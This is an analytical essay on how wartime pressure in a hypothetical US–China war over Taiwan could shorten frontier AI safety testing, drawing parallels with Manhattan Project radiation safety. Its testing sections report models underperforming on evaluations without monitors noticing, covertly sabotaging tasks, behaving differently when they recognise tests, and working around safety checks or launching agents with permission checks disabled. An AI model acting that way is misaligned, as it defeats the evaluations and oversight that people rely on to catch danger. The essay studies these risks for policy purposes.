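# Wartime relaxation of safety testing for frontier AI in a US–China war over Taiwan

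## The imagined war and how frontier AI is tested in peacetime

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Before releasing one, companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do safety testing to find out what harm the model could do and whether the measures meant to limit that harm work. This testing requires skilled people and expensive computers, and it sometimes delays a release by weeks. Relaxing it in wartime would mean cutting it short, or going ahead before it is complete, because the war made the delay seem unacceptable.

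The imagined war is between the United States and China over Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, which AI developers everywhere depend on. No such war has happened, so any claim about how developers would behave in one is an inference from how they behave now and what governments did in earlier wars.

### Three scenarios

In the first scenario, China blockades Taiwan by stopping or turning back the ships and aircraft that supply it, but American and Chinese forces do not fight. In the second, they fight, and the war ends within weeks because China takes the island, gives up or agrees to a ceasefire. In the third, the war lasts a year or more, and both countries have to turn their industries to replacing what they lose. A real crisis could shift from one scenario to another, and the people making decisions in its first week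 would not know which one they were in.

US officials think China is unlikely to invade Taiwan soon. In their annual threat assessment of March 18, 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that China does not plan to invade in 2027 and has no fixed timeline for unification. They added that Chinese officials see a landing as carrying "a high risk of failure", as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). By October, US officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, even though Xi Jinping told his military to be ready by 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Reuters' sources gave two main reasons. An anti-corruption campaign has reduced a seven-member military commission to two active members, including Xi, and readiness has suffered. Beijing also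 wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The sources expect the danger to grow from 2028 on if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term.

Some commentators were not reassured by the March assessment. The Washington Times (2026) described it as minimizing the threat from China. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) pointed to preparations that are hard to dismiss: civilian ferries modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, equipment for landing forces without a port, dozens of hardened air bases and a fast-growing missile force. The two views are compatible up to a point, since a country can spend years preparing for an invasion it has not decided to launch.

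There is much less evidence about how long a war would last. One US official told Reuters that China had learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran to move quickly and not get bogged down. China would therefore want a short war, but this is a weak basis for a forecast because Russia also wanted one in 2022. None of these assessments gives odds for a blockade or for a war of a year or more, so it is best to reason about the three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

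### Why the length of the war matters

Training and releasing a model takes time, and a war can change only the steps that are still to come. For example, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and gave the model to a small number of outside partners in April. It released the first model of that class to the general public on June 9 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Successors followed on September 1 and on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The general release of a comparable model thus came 15 weeks after first internal use, and the next two releases came at intervals of 12 and 10 weeks.

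A six-week war, wherever it fell in that calendar, would very likely be too short for anyone to plan, train and ship a new frontier model. But it could change whether the remaining tests on existing models go ahead, who gets access to those models and which protections stay on. Some of these changes could happen in a day. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Fable is for everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser restrictions in areas such as biology. Anthropic could therefore give a customer the less restricted version without training anything.

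A war of a year or more would span four or five releases at that pace, and it could affect training too. Developers would have to decide under pressure how much effort to put into teaching a new model to refuse dangerous requests, and whether to stop a training run when something went wrong. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after agents running one of its cyberattack tests compromised a third party's systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in certain frontier training while staff hardened the infrastructure, and a longer hold on some larger runs, the biggest of which restarted on August 28. A two-week delay is bearable in peacetime, but it would take up a third of a six-week war. In a long war each pause would take up a smaller share of the time, but developers would face the argument against pausing again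 with every new model.

A blockade is harder to classify. It could last long enough to affect training, but developers would be preparing for a war rather than supplying one, and any argument for moving faster would depend on a guess about what would happen next.

### One release, step by step

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The accompanying report on tests and safeguards, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers the whole sequence in unusual detail. Much of what OpenAI tests for comes from its safety framework, a published policy that specifies which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. This policy, called the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels for them, High and Critical.

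Those categories reflect two concerns. People might misuse the model, for instance to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The model might also take harmful actions that nobody authorized, and in the extreme case humans would lose control of it. Cyberattacks fall under both concerns, and OpenAI planned for a criminal using Astra to break into well-defended systems as well as for Astra breaking into them without being asked.

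The first step is capability evaluation, which means testing whether a model can do something dangerous. Developers start this during training. Anthropic tests several saved copies of a model, including "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, because a model that refuses questions about a pathogen may still be able to answer them. One of OpenAI's many tests of Astra was a set of 322 questions on fixing problems in virology experiments. Astra scored 56%, compared with the 31% that OpenAI took as roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra passed three of the four thresholds that OpenAI uses as indicators of High biological capability, and OpenAI treated it as High.

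The cybersecurity tests took longer. In one, experts gave Astra a browser's source code and a goal, then supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack, but against a build that turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A developer in a hurry could skip a test like this but could not complete it in an afternoon. Based on this attack and other results, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

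By this point employees may already be using the model. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It carries its own risks because the model works on the company's code and systems. OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits, before staff could use them. It then restricted their use for a period, with monitoring that alerted people who could stop the work. Such checks before internal use are recent. In February, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so.

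Testers next examine the safeguards, which limit harm from a capable model by training it to refuse, filtering out dangerous exchanges, monitoring its use, or protecting the weights from theft. In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and try to get past these measures, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. OpenAI's red-teamers retried old jailbreaks on Astra, varied them systematically and ran automated searches for new ones. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added countermeasures. One measured part of the effort used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100 chip, counting only the model under attack. With 10,000 such chips, that would take less than a day. Finding a weakness, repairing it and testing again takes longer than this figure suggests, but computing power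 is clearly a large part of what the work requires.

Developers also measure how often safeguards work when nobody is making a sophisticated attempt to bypass them, and how often they block legitimate requests. OpenAI gave Astra a safety score of 0.998 out of 1 on its own set of the most severe biology prompts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found in a separate test that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so the results do not contradict each other, but they do show why a second tester is useful.

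SecureBio was one of several outside evaluators. Irregular, a security laboratory, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. Four private red-teaming organizations looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it had limited time and could not complete part of the work.

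The company decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

Staged deployment is release to progressively larger groups of users, with a check between stages. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to a wider set of defenders, while ordinary users got a more restricted version. Anthropic followed a similar pattern in the spring. When it opened Fable 5 to the public after the restricted preview, it set the safeguards cautiously, so queries on some topics went to a weaker model instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

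OpenAI monitors Astra after release with two systems. One checks for misuse by people, and the other checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. Either can intervene during a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the second system may miss things and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

### What the law requires

Much of this sequence is voluntary. Anthropic describes its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary, and it decided to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release even though the policy did not require it to. But the law now applies to some of the steps. Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as two regimes it has to deal with.

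California's act mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but it largely chooses its own tests. The EU's AI Act goes further. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (in effect, red-teaming), reduce the serious risks they find, and report serious incidents. The code of practice is an optional way to show that they comply. Capability evaluation and red-teaming therefore have a legal basis for models sold in Europe, as does publishing an account of them in California. Staged deployment has a much weaker legal basis, because neither regime requires developers to release a model to a small group of users first. The same is true of a pause like the one OpenAI made in the summer of 2026.

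### How good the tests are

Developers admit that their current testing methods are imperfect. OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting or more time might reveal abilities that its testers missed. Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI built a new set of tasks from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Anthropic reported in April that, late in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, it had found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. It also said that its conclusions increasingly rest on subjective judgment, because the model had reached the ceiling of many of the tests with clear scores.

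A capable model might also do badly on tests on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing, and can sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. These findings come largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

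## Forms that relaxation could take and what each one loses

Suppose a developer finishes training a frontier model just as a war over Taiwan begins. The developer has planned eight weeks of testing, but the government wants the model in four. Under the plan, automated capability evaluations take up week 1. In weeks 2 to 4, staff build safeguards and red-teamers attack them. Outside reviewers examine the finished product in weeks 5 to 8. A laboratory study in which untrained people try to carry out biological procedures with the model's help runs for all eight weeks.

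The developer could run tests in parallel, shorten them, postpone some until after release, exempt one class of user, raise the level of risk it counts as acceptable, or suspend its safety framework. It would probably combine several of these.

### The six forms

If the tests ran in parallel, the outside reviewers would start in week 1, before the safeguards were finished. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, saved time similarly by overlapping stages of its trials. Every test would keep its full length, so the loss would be small, but reviewers would spend time on a version that nobody will use, and red-teamers would not yet know which capabilities most need guarding. Few outsiders would notice the change, because the published report would list the same tests. The developer could return to the old order with its next model. Running tests in parallel cannot shorten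 the longest one, however. Everything else would finish by week 4, but the laboratory study would take four more weeks.

The developer might shorten its study of how much the model helps novices with biology, which would weaken evidence that is already thin. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half of the novices had AI models and the rest had only the internet. Nine people completed the core sequence of tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a four-week version would probably have had a lower chance. Outside testers can tell when their own testing time has been cut. Other people have to compare the number of trials in one published report with the number in the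 last, if the developer includes it. The developer can run the missing weeks later, but by then people are using the model.

A developer that postpones the second half of the study eventually learns everything it would have learned, but too late to prevent harm that happens first. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, it can still respond to a bad result in week 8 by adding a filter or withdrawing the model, though withdrawal becomes difficult once a military headquarters has planned around the model. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot get the copies back. Outsiders might also find out late. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and generally discloses departures from its stated safeguards in the next one. It must publish an analysis sooner when it publicly releases a significantly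 more capable model, but a loosened safeguard on an existing model could go unreported until after a six-week war had ended.

An exemption would keep the eight-week schedule for the public but give one group, most likely the armed forces, the model immediately. The developer would then not learn how the model behaves when that group uses it, and the public tests are a poor substitute because soldiers would give it different tools, data and instructions. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, argues that testing before public release does not hold back the military, since agencies can get models earlier through partnerships with companies. This is right about speed, and it gives a wartime government a reason to leave public testing alone, but such early access is itself an exemption unless somebody tests the military's version first. Secrecy makes exemptions especially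 hard to detect. Anthropic promises to disclose when it has redacted something from a risk report, but the reason it gives may be very general. Ending an exemption also requires the exempted group's cooperation, and the developer may be unable to access a copy on a classified network.

A developer that raises the level of acceptable risk can run every test in full and release the model anyway. For example, if it had planned to require safeguards that stop 95% of dangerous requests and they stop 85%, it can decide to accept 85%. Unlike the other forms, this loses no information, so people can later work out what risk the developer took. The change is easy to see if the old threshold was in writing and the developer has to publish changes to its policy, as Anthropic must by the day they take effect. It is much harder to see if the threshold is a matter of judgement. In September 2026 Anthropic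 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low" and released Claude Fable 5.1. It did not have to change its policy, which asks it to explain why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic attributed the new rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and nothing suggests that it was lowering its standards, but a company that was lowering them might leave much the same evidence. A developer could quickly restore the old standard, but the models it had already released would stay in use.

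Suspending the framework removes the obligation to test, write up the results and get approval. Some testing would presumably continue, because engineers want to know whether their product works. But nobody would have to record what they left out, so a later investigator might be unable to tell what the company knew. If the company announced the suspension, it would be the most visible of these choices. If the company kept quiet, its own staff would be the most likely to notice. Anthropic, for example, shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who could ask why one had not arrived. Everyone else depends on what the company chooses to publish, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that even the regular reports rest largely on self-reporting. Suspension is probably also the slowest choice to undo, because teams move to other work and models trained in the gap have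 no earlier results to compare with.

### What a smaller number of trials can show

The loss from shortening tests is easiest to calculate when they are automated. Suppose the plan includes 30,000 simulated sessions in which the model works on a task as an agent, and it does nothing seriously harmful in any of them. If the true rate of harmful sessions is p, the chance that n independent sessions all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the highest rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the bound is roughly 3/n, or 1 in 10,000 here. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a particular operation.

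If a test of 30,000 sessions finds no harmful ones, the upper bound on the rate of harmful sessions is 1 in 10,000. With only 3,000 sessions, it is 1 in 1,000. If customers run a million sessions a day, a clean result on the longer test is consistent with up to 100 harmful sessions daily, and on the shorter test with up to 1,000. The real number could be zero in both cases, but a developer that runs only the shorter test can't rule out 1,000.

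When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety checks, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. These cases were not disasters, because the model was trying to finish the user's task. If a behaviour occurs at a rate of exactly 0.01%, 3,000 independent trials would miss it about 74% of the time, while 30,000 would miss it about 5% of the time.

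Real trials are not independent, however. Developers usually write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times, and a model that behaves well in one run of a scenario will probably behave well in the next. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike runs of the same scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than any two sessions) to 1 (identical). The table assumes a ρ of 0.1 only as an illustration, because ρ cannot be estimated from a test with no failures.

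| Sessions run | Arrangement | Worth this many independent trials | Upper bound | Harmful sessions per million that the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | all independent | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 300 scenarios, 100 runs each | about 2,750 | 1 in 920 | 1,090 |
| 3,000 | all independent | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 300 scenarios, 10 runs each | about 1,580 | 1 in 530 | 1,900 |
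| 3,000 | 30 scenarios, 100 runs each | about 275 | 1 in 92 | 10,900 |

On these numbers, a developer that has to cut its sessions by nine-tenths should cut the repeats and keep the scenarios. That weakens the bound by less than a factor of two, whereas dropping nine scenarios in ten weakens it by a factor of ten. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, so the bound does not apply to a hostile intelligence service that searches for the one prompt that works and then uses it repeatedly.

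A model that can recognize a test is a more serious problem, because running more trials does not solve it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence that this happens. Anthropic's researchers looked inside a model and found signs of test recognition on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In one worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If its behaviour is 20 percentage points better in tests than in use, it schemes 25% of the time in use, which is over the limit. The paper also proves that such a gap cannot be detected from an average score, however many runs go into it. A model that always passes in one setting and always fails in the other can have the same average as a model that passes half the time everywhere.

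How often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests in which models control simulated robots, one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. Across the whole experiment, however, recognition had no systematic effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another, with open-weight models, in which it had at most a small effect on their answers. Even so, the problem may be growing. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

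This means some cuts lose less safety information than they appear to, while others lose more. If a model behaves differently in tests, the last 27,000 sessions provided less evidence than the 3/n rule implies. The tests worth protecting compare the model's behavior on the same task in a test-like setting and a realistic one. They take extra work, so a developer in a hurry could easily leave them out.

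### Why slow tests would go first

Automated tests need computers and can run in parallel. Slow tests depend on people, laboratories and the growth of cells, so extra money does little to speed them up. Even a study with no laboratory work can take months. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten novices spent two months answering biology questions with and without AI help.

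Developers already treat the two kinds differently. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model that the policy covers goes through automated "Scalable Evaluations", which are designed to keep up with more frequent releases. Slower "Deep Dives", such as laboratory studies and assessments by outside experts, are meant to check whether the automated results are valid. They happen if the company's Safety Advisory Group asks for them, and outside evaluation also depends on what is "available and feasible". OpenAI could therefore leave out a slow test in wartime without breaking or changing its policy.

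Dropping slow tests would arguably lose little, because even in peacetime an eight-week study often finishes too late to inform the decision to release a particular model. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while the trial by Hong and colleagues was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. Anthropic (2026) raised the same problem with laboratory studies in general, saying that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

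But the results still help in judging the next model. Benchmarks had suggested that AI could greatly help novices, but the trial found no significant difference, with 5.2% of those using AI completing the core tasks compared with 6.6% of those without it. A later statistical analysis estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, though they don't show that it is high either. A developer that kept only the quick tests might therefore withhold a useful model unnecessarily, or release a dangerous one because it had grown used to the warning signs.

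### What cutting would save

Testing is cheap compared with training. Wilson put a good set of evaluations at about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million that Google spent on training its Gemini model. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander assumed that the testing in proposed US laws would cost a big company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1%. Both writers were arguing that safety rules would not burden the US too much, and their figures are rough. But even if the costs were several times higher, saving money would not be a good reason to cut tests.

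Saving time is a better reason to relax testing. At the recent pace of Anthropic's releases, an eight-week wait would hold a model back for most of the time it was the company's best. Neither estimate includes the cost of losing those weeks in a war, or of a halt to training like the one OpenAI made in the summer of 2026. Both also assume that a developer can buy more computing power as needed, which might not be possible if the war cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan. Running 3,000 sessions instead of 30,000 would free some computing power but save few days. To release the model a month early, the developer would have to give up the laboratory study, the outside review or the time for repairs.

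### Hard cases

Staged deployment can look like relaxation even when the developer runs its full assessments. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners, for defensive cybersecurity only, it still ran them all, including some, such as tests for political bias, that mattered little for so few users. The release would have been an exemption if the defenders had received the model before the tests relevant to them were complete. Restricting access to trustworthy people reduces misuse, but it does not stop a model from damaging a bank's network through its own unauthorized actions. A defender-only release could therefore skip some misuse tests but would still need the alignment tests.

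A military copy with fewer refusals is harder to classify. If it differs from the public version only in its filters, much as Claude Mythos 5.1 differs from Claude Fable 5.1, the capability results carry over and only the safeguard tests need repeating. Anthropic stated which of those two versions it used in each test, so the results are easy to sort. Retraining the model to refuse less changes the weights, so the earlier alignment results may no longer hold. OpenAI counts a significant change in how people can use an existing model as a new deployment if the change makes earlier reports inapplicable. A developer that tested the military version for its intended use and applied the usual standard would not be relaxing its testing, even though the model would answer questions that the public version refuses. Relying on the public version's results to save time would be an exemption, even if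 the contract used another term.

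## Radiation limits and weapon safety in wartime nuclear programmes

Between 1942 and 1945 the US government built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, and had to decide how much radiation its workers could safely take in. No government has yet had to make a similar wartime decision about how much testing a frontier AI model needs. The project's doctors set limits for plutonium in secret and against a deadline, when hardly anyone had seen the metal. Their record is mixed. Three weeks before the first bomb test they made the plutonium limit five times stricter, but that spring they had also begun injecting plutonium into hospital patients.

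### The tolerance dose

Before the war, radiologists worked to a "tolerance dose", an amount of radiation they believed a person could receive every day without harm. The US figure was 0.1 roentgen a day, or about 30 a year (the roentgen measures exposure to X-rays and gamma rays). Wartime experiments essentially upheld this standard, according to *Maximum Permissible Dose*. But a handbook issued by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in August 1945 still defined tolerance as a dose causing "no observable impairment", a weak test for cancers that take a decade or more to appear.

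Radioactive material inside the body needed a separate limit. Doctors knew of the danger from workers who had licked their brushes while painting watch dials with radium, many of whom later developed bone disease or cancer. Just before the war, an expert committee set the limit for radium at 0.1 microgram fixed in the body. As little as 1 or 2 micrograms could cause cancer. The presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) reported in 1995 that the expert committee's chairman recalled wanting a level that members would accept for their own wives and daughters.

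The Manhattan Project set up a Health Division in Chicago in July 1942 under the radiologist Robert Stone. According to the Nuclear Museum, Stone wrote the next year that so many people had never before received so much radiation. The Manhattan District (1946), the army organization in charge, wrote in an official history that the medical programme's purpose was to speed up the project by protecting employees' health. It also acknowledged that secrecy caused some duplicated research, because related teams could exchange only the minimum of information.

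### A limit for plutonium

In January 1944 Glenn Seaborg, one of plutonium's discoverers, told Stone that he was "seriously worried" about the people in his section, who would soon be handling much larger amounts of it. Within days the project's managers adopted a limit of 5 micrograms in the body. *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments* (Moss and Eckhardt, 1995), published in Los Alamos's own journal, gives the derivation. Nobody had data on how the body handles plutonium, so the doctors scaled up from the radium limit of 0.1 microgram. Plutonium has about 0.06 times the radioactivity of the same mass of radium, which implied a limit roughly 17 times higher. Allowing for the energy of the particles each gives off, including those from radium's decay products, raised the factor to about 50, and so the limit to 5 micrograms.

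This assumed that the body treats plutonium and radium alike. To test this, the project gave the Berkeley physician Joseph Hamilton 11 milligrams of plutonium for experiments on rats, about 2% of everything its pilot reactor had produced by then. Hamilton and researchers in Chicago found that animals excreted plutonium much more slowly than radium, and that it settled on bone surfaces close to the marrow. At doses that killed animals within 30 days, the two metals were about equally toxic. At lower doses plutonium was less toxic, but typically by a factor of 4 rather than 50.

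In May 1945 Wright Langham, a Los Alamos biochemist, proposed removing workers from plutonium work once they had 1 microgram in their bodies. He thought this limit was probably much lower than necessary, but that it would take care of "the medico-legal aspect" and reduce the chance of poisoning someone if plutonium proved more toxic than expected. The project's medical office adopted the limit in late June. Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, set a lower limit of 0.5 micrograms because its workers handled the material remotely. At the time, many people at Los Alamos were working seven days a week to prepare for a test in July.

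Enforcing the limit was harder than setting it. Animal experiments suggested that the body passes 0.01% of its plutonium in urine each day. A worker carrying 1 microgram would pass a tenth of a billionth of a gram, enough for about seven counts a minute on the laboratory's detector. Plutonium dust from the worker's hands could easily produce more counts than that. In a trial, samples that workers collected at home averaged 20 counts, while samples collected in a special ward after two days away from work averaged 2.2. Chicago had a method that worked at the 5-microgram level by the summer of 1944, but Los Alamos had no adequate test for 1 microgram until February 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, approved the research but asked that fewer than ten people work on it because of "many urgent problems" elsewhere.

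Until then Los Alamos relied on masks, gloves and swabs of workers' noses. But in June 1945 Louis Hempelmann, who ran the laboratory's Health Group, wrote that exposures among the people recovering plutonium from waste seemed to be "getting completely out of hand". He planned to advise removing each man once tests showed that he had reached the limit. This would protect individuals and take skilled workers off the job, but it would not require the laboratory to stop the process that was contaminating them.

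For secrecy, only authorized people could know about plutonium, and documents called it "product" or "49". Other workers could follow safety rules but could not learn the full reason for them. The Los Alamos handbook that explained the hazards in detail to the chemistry and metallurgy division came out on August 17, 1945, just after Japan announced its surrender.

Production costs did eventually lead officials to loosen a plutonium limit, but in peacetime. In September 1949, experts from the United States, Britain and Canada agreed on a limit of 0.1 microgram. Langham disputed the science and objected that the limit could drastically reduce Los Alamos's productivity and add millions of dollars to its building costs. In January 1950, five men met in Washington without taking minutes, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the Manhattan Project's civilian successor, settled on 0.5 microgram.

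### The plutonium injections

To work out from a urine reading how much plutonium was in someone's body, doctors needed to know how fast humans excrete it. Rates in animals varied up to fivefold between species. Moss and Eckhardt write that there was no time for more animal experiments, so the researchers experimented on people. On April 10, 1945, at the project's hospital in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a doctor injected 4.7 micrograms of plutonium into a man in his fifties who was recovering from a car accident. By mid-May, doctors had also injected patients in Chicago and San Francisco.

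On September 5, 1945, three days after Japan signed the surrender, doctors and scientists met in Rochester, New York, to plan ten more plutonium injections. By 1947, 18 patients had been injected, only three of them before the fighting ended, so wartime urgency can explain why the experiments began but not why most of them took place. The Manhattan District (1947) recorded in a supplement to its history that a research programme drawn up in December 1946 still included studies of plutonium in human subjects.

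The Rochester plan gave each patient 5 micrograms of plutonium, five times the amount at which Los Alamos would by then take a worker off plutonium work. The doctors expected no immediate illness, and they tried to reduce the risk of cancer by choosing patients who would probably die of something else first. This depended on correct diagnoses, but the San Francisco patient, who supposedly had stomach cancer and six months to live, turned out to have an ulcer and lived for almost 21 years.

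In 1974, investigators examined 16 surviving patient charts and found evidence of consent in only one. That patient was the only one injected with plutonium after the Atomic Energy Commission began to require consent. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments judged the experiments unethical, although it could not establish whether they physically harmed any particular patient, and it accepted that the results still help to protect nuclear workers. It also noted that doctors in the 1940s often experimented on patients without their knowledge. Disregard for consent was already common in civilian hospitals, although the war gave these doctors a purpose and a secret substance.

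ACHRE found that the commission kept the experiments secret from 1947 mainly because it was concerned about liability and publicity. One of its officials warned of "a devastating lawsuit". Managers at one of its laboratories said releasing the reports would not harm the national interest, but the commission still refused. The main report was not publicly available until 1971. According to the physicians' organization IPPNW (2023), Barton Hacker hinted at human experiments without describing them in *The Dragon's Tail* (1987), his official history of radiation safety in the project.

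### Fallout from the Trinity test

The Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, in a test called Trinity. Two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, had warned that radioactive dust might fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation. In June, Hempelmann's deputy James Nolan took a safety plan to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Nolan later recalled, in an interview published by the National Security Archive (2024), that Groves asked whether he was a propagandist for the Hearst newspapers. Groves feared that an evacuation would attract the press, but he eventually accepted monitoring and an evacuation plan, partly to avoid legal trouble.

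Nolan's plan had assumed that nobody should receive more than 5 roentgens at one exposure. Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved evacuation only if people's total dose reached 60 to 100 roentgens, the amount the pre-war standard allowed over 600 to 1,000 days. The monitoring left out radioactive material that people might inhale or swallow. The army stationed about 140 soldiers nearby with supplies for 450 evacuees, and officials prepared a press release blaming gas shells in an exploded ammunition dump.

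The project took more thorough precautions for its own staff. *Radiation Safety at the Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* records that a health group of 35 people served the test. Scientists who returned to the site of the explosion wore film badges to measure their dose and had time limits in areas known to have high radiation.

The planners had overlooked some people living outside the site in the path of the fallout. Hempelmann estimated that the Ratliffs, grandparents raising their grandson on a ranch, received 47 roentgens in two weeks, when the allowable amount was 1.4. Stafford Warren, the project's medical director, told Groves that the dust had been a very serious potential hazard across a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. In a private letter to Nolan, he called it a "narrow escape" and said the steady wind originally planned for would have caused "a high mortality". He recommended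 that any future test take place at least 150 miles from where people lived.

A 2010 report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, quoted in NukeWatch's *Trinity Test*, found that nobody had warned residents before the test, told them about the hazards afterwards or evacuated them. In 1947 a health care provider in Roswell wrote to Warren that she recalled about 35 infant deaths there in the month after the test. His assistant replied that he could find no relevant data, according to a statement in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021). Her letter does not establish that fallout caused the deaths, but the reply shows how little anyone had done to find out. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout could account for 9.7% of thyroid cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945, and 0.3% of all their cancers.

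### Two deaths after the surrender

Two Los Alamos physicists also died after accidents with the same plutonium core. They were studying how close it could come to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around the core to reflect neutrons back into it. He was working at night with only a guard in the room, against the laboratory's safety rules. He dropped a brick onto the assembly, received a massive dose of radiation and died 25 days later.

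On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment, using a screwdriver to hold two halves of a beryllium shell apart. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin died nine days later, and Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand. Japan had announced its surrender before either accident. Some hurried wartime habits may have persisted, but by May 1946 no wartime deadline could justify this method.

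### A missile test during the Cuban crisis

Continuing routine activities during a crisis can also make weapons less safe. In October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and raised its alert level, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had an Atlas missile ready for a routine test launch. Crews were putting nuclear warheads on the missiles around it. The base launched the test missile anyway, as the political scientist Scott Sagan recounts in *The Limits of Safety*, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2010). Soviet observers who detected the launch might have mistaken it for an attack.

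This danger arose without anyone removing a safeguard. The test had been acceptable a week earlier, but the crisis had changed how it could look to outsiders. An AI developer could make the same mistake. In 2026, an OpenAI cyberattack test compromised a third party's systems, which was an embarrassment in peacetime. If a similar test reached a Chinese company's network during a blockade of Taiwan, Beijing might treat it as an American attack.

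### Whose risks the project took seriously

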